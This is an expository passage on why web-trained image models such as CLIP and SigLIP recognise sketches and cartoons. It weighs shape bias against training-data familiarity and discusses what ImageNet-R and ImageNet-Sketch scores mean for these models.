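Networks trained on web images also use shape better than a standard ResNet-50. CLIP came closest to people when Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time. SigLIP, another network trained on images and text, did far better than ResNet-50 on the visual anagrams. Better use of shape could be why these networks recognise renditions so well, or both abilities could be effects of their training images.

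A network trained on photographs and cartoons of lobsters may learn to use the outline of the claws in both, because the cartoons have no realistic shell texture. It would then recognise a new cartoon because it had learned to use shape better. Alternatively, it might learn the flat colours and thick lines of cartoon lobsters as a separate set of patterns and continue to recognise real lobsters by their shells. It could still give more shape answers on cue-conflict images, because those look partly like artwork.

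Training on drawings can raise shape bias, as it did for the ResNet-18 that learned to match photographs with sketches. High shape bias alone therefore cannot show why a web-trained model is accurate on renditions.

The networks from the 2024 experiment would allow a better test of the texture account. The network trained only on photographs and the one trained with 13 million renditions have the same architecture and almost the same accuracy on photographs, but very different accuracy on renditions. If both lost the same amount of accuracy when researchers removed texture from photographs, the added renditions would have improved accuracy on renditions without reducing reliance on texture. If the network trained with renditions lost less, the texture account would gain support, though the added renditions could still have reduced reliance on texture and improved accuracy on renditions separately.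 Mayilvahanan and colleagues did not measure shape bias or reliance on texture in these networks, but they suggest that adding more photographs is not enough to stop networks from relying on features such as texture.

The definition of renditions makes the result compatible with both accounts. The 13 million added images have flat or simplified textures, so a network cannot classify them by realistic fur or feathers. According to the texture account, training on these images should force the network to learn shape. According to the unfamiliarity account, it helps because the test images are no longer unfamiliar. The experiment shows that a lack of training examples causes many of the failures on renditions, but it does not show what a network learns from those examples.

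Photographs reduce the number of renditions needed, which is weak evidence against the idea that a network learns drawings entirely separately. If it did, photographs of lobsters should help little in recognising drawn ones. But the features that carry over could be local contours, global shape or even colour.

### What a high score means for a web-trained model

For a network trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet-R measures how well what it learned from photographs carries over to renditions. It measures something different for CLIP, which has already learned from millions of drawings. Radford and colleagues acknowledge this when they describe the hope that training on so many kinds of image will make all test data "effectively in-distribution".

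This approach works less well on kinds of images missing from the training data. OpenAI describes CLIP's generalisation to such images as still poor and gives the example of handwritten digits, of which CLIP recognised 88% compared with 99.75% for people. Digits are very simple line drawings, so CLIP's success with sketches evidently doesn't extend to every image made of lines.

Models trained on different web collections can score quite differently. The two versions of CLIP in the earlier table differ by less than half a point on ImageNet, but the one trained on LAION is 7 points more accurate on sketches. Near duplicates cannot explain all of this difference, because LAION has them for only 3.1% of the sketches. LAION may contain more drawings, or drawings closer in style to ImageNet-Sketch. On the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A, the version trained on OpenAI's images is almost 10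 points more accurate. A higher score on ImageNet-Sketch can therefore reflect the choice of training images as much as any improvement in the network or the training method.

High scores still show that a model can recognise renditions, which is what matters to someone sorting clip art or searching a museum's collection, but they don't show whether the model would have recognised them after training on photographs alone. When a developer does not publish the training images, outsiders cannot count the renditions among them or repeat the filtering experiments on them.

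The two test sets are still useful for comparing networks trained on the same images, as in the experiments that replaced photographs with renditions. Researchers could also leave one style at a time out of the training data. For example, they could train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons but no embroidery, then test it on the embroidered objects in ImageNet-R. Success would show that the network had learned something general about depictions, which accuracy on familiar styles cannot show.

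ImageNet-Sketch may also become less informative well before models reach 100%. The LAION-trained CLIP recognised at most about 69% of the sketches even when its training data contained almost exact copies of them. Some of its errors may come from captions that did not name the object, and a larger network might avoid others. But the wrong labels and ambiguous drawings in the test set would limit any model's accuracy.
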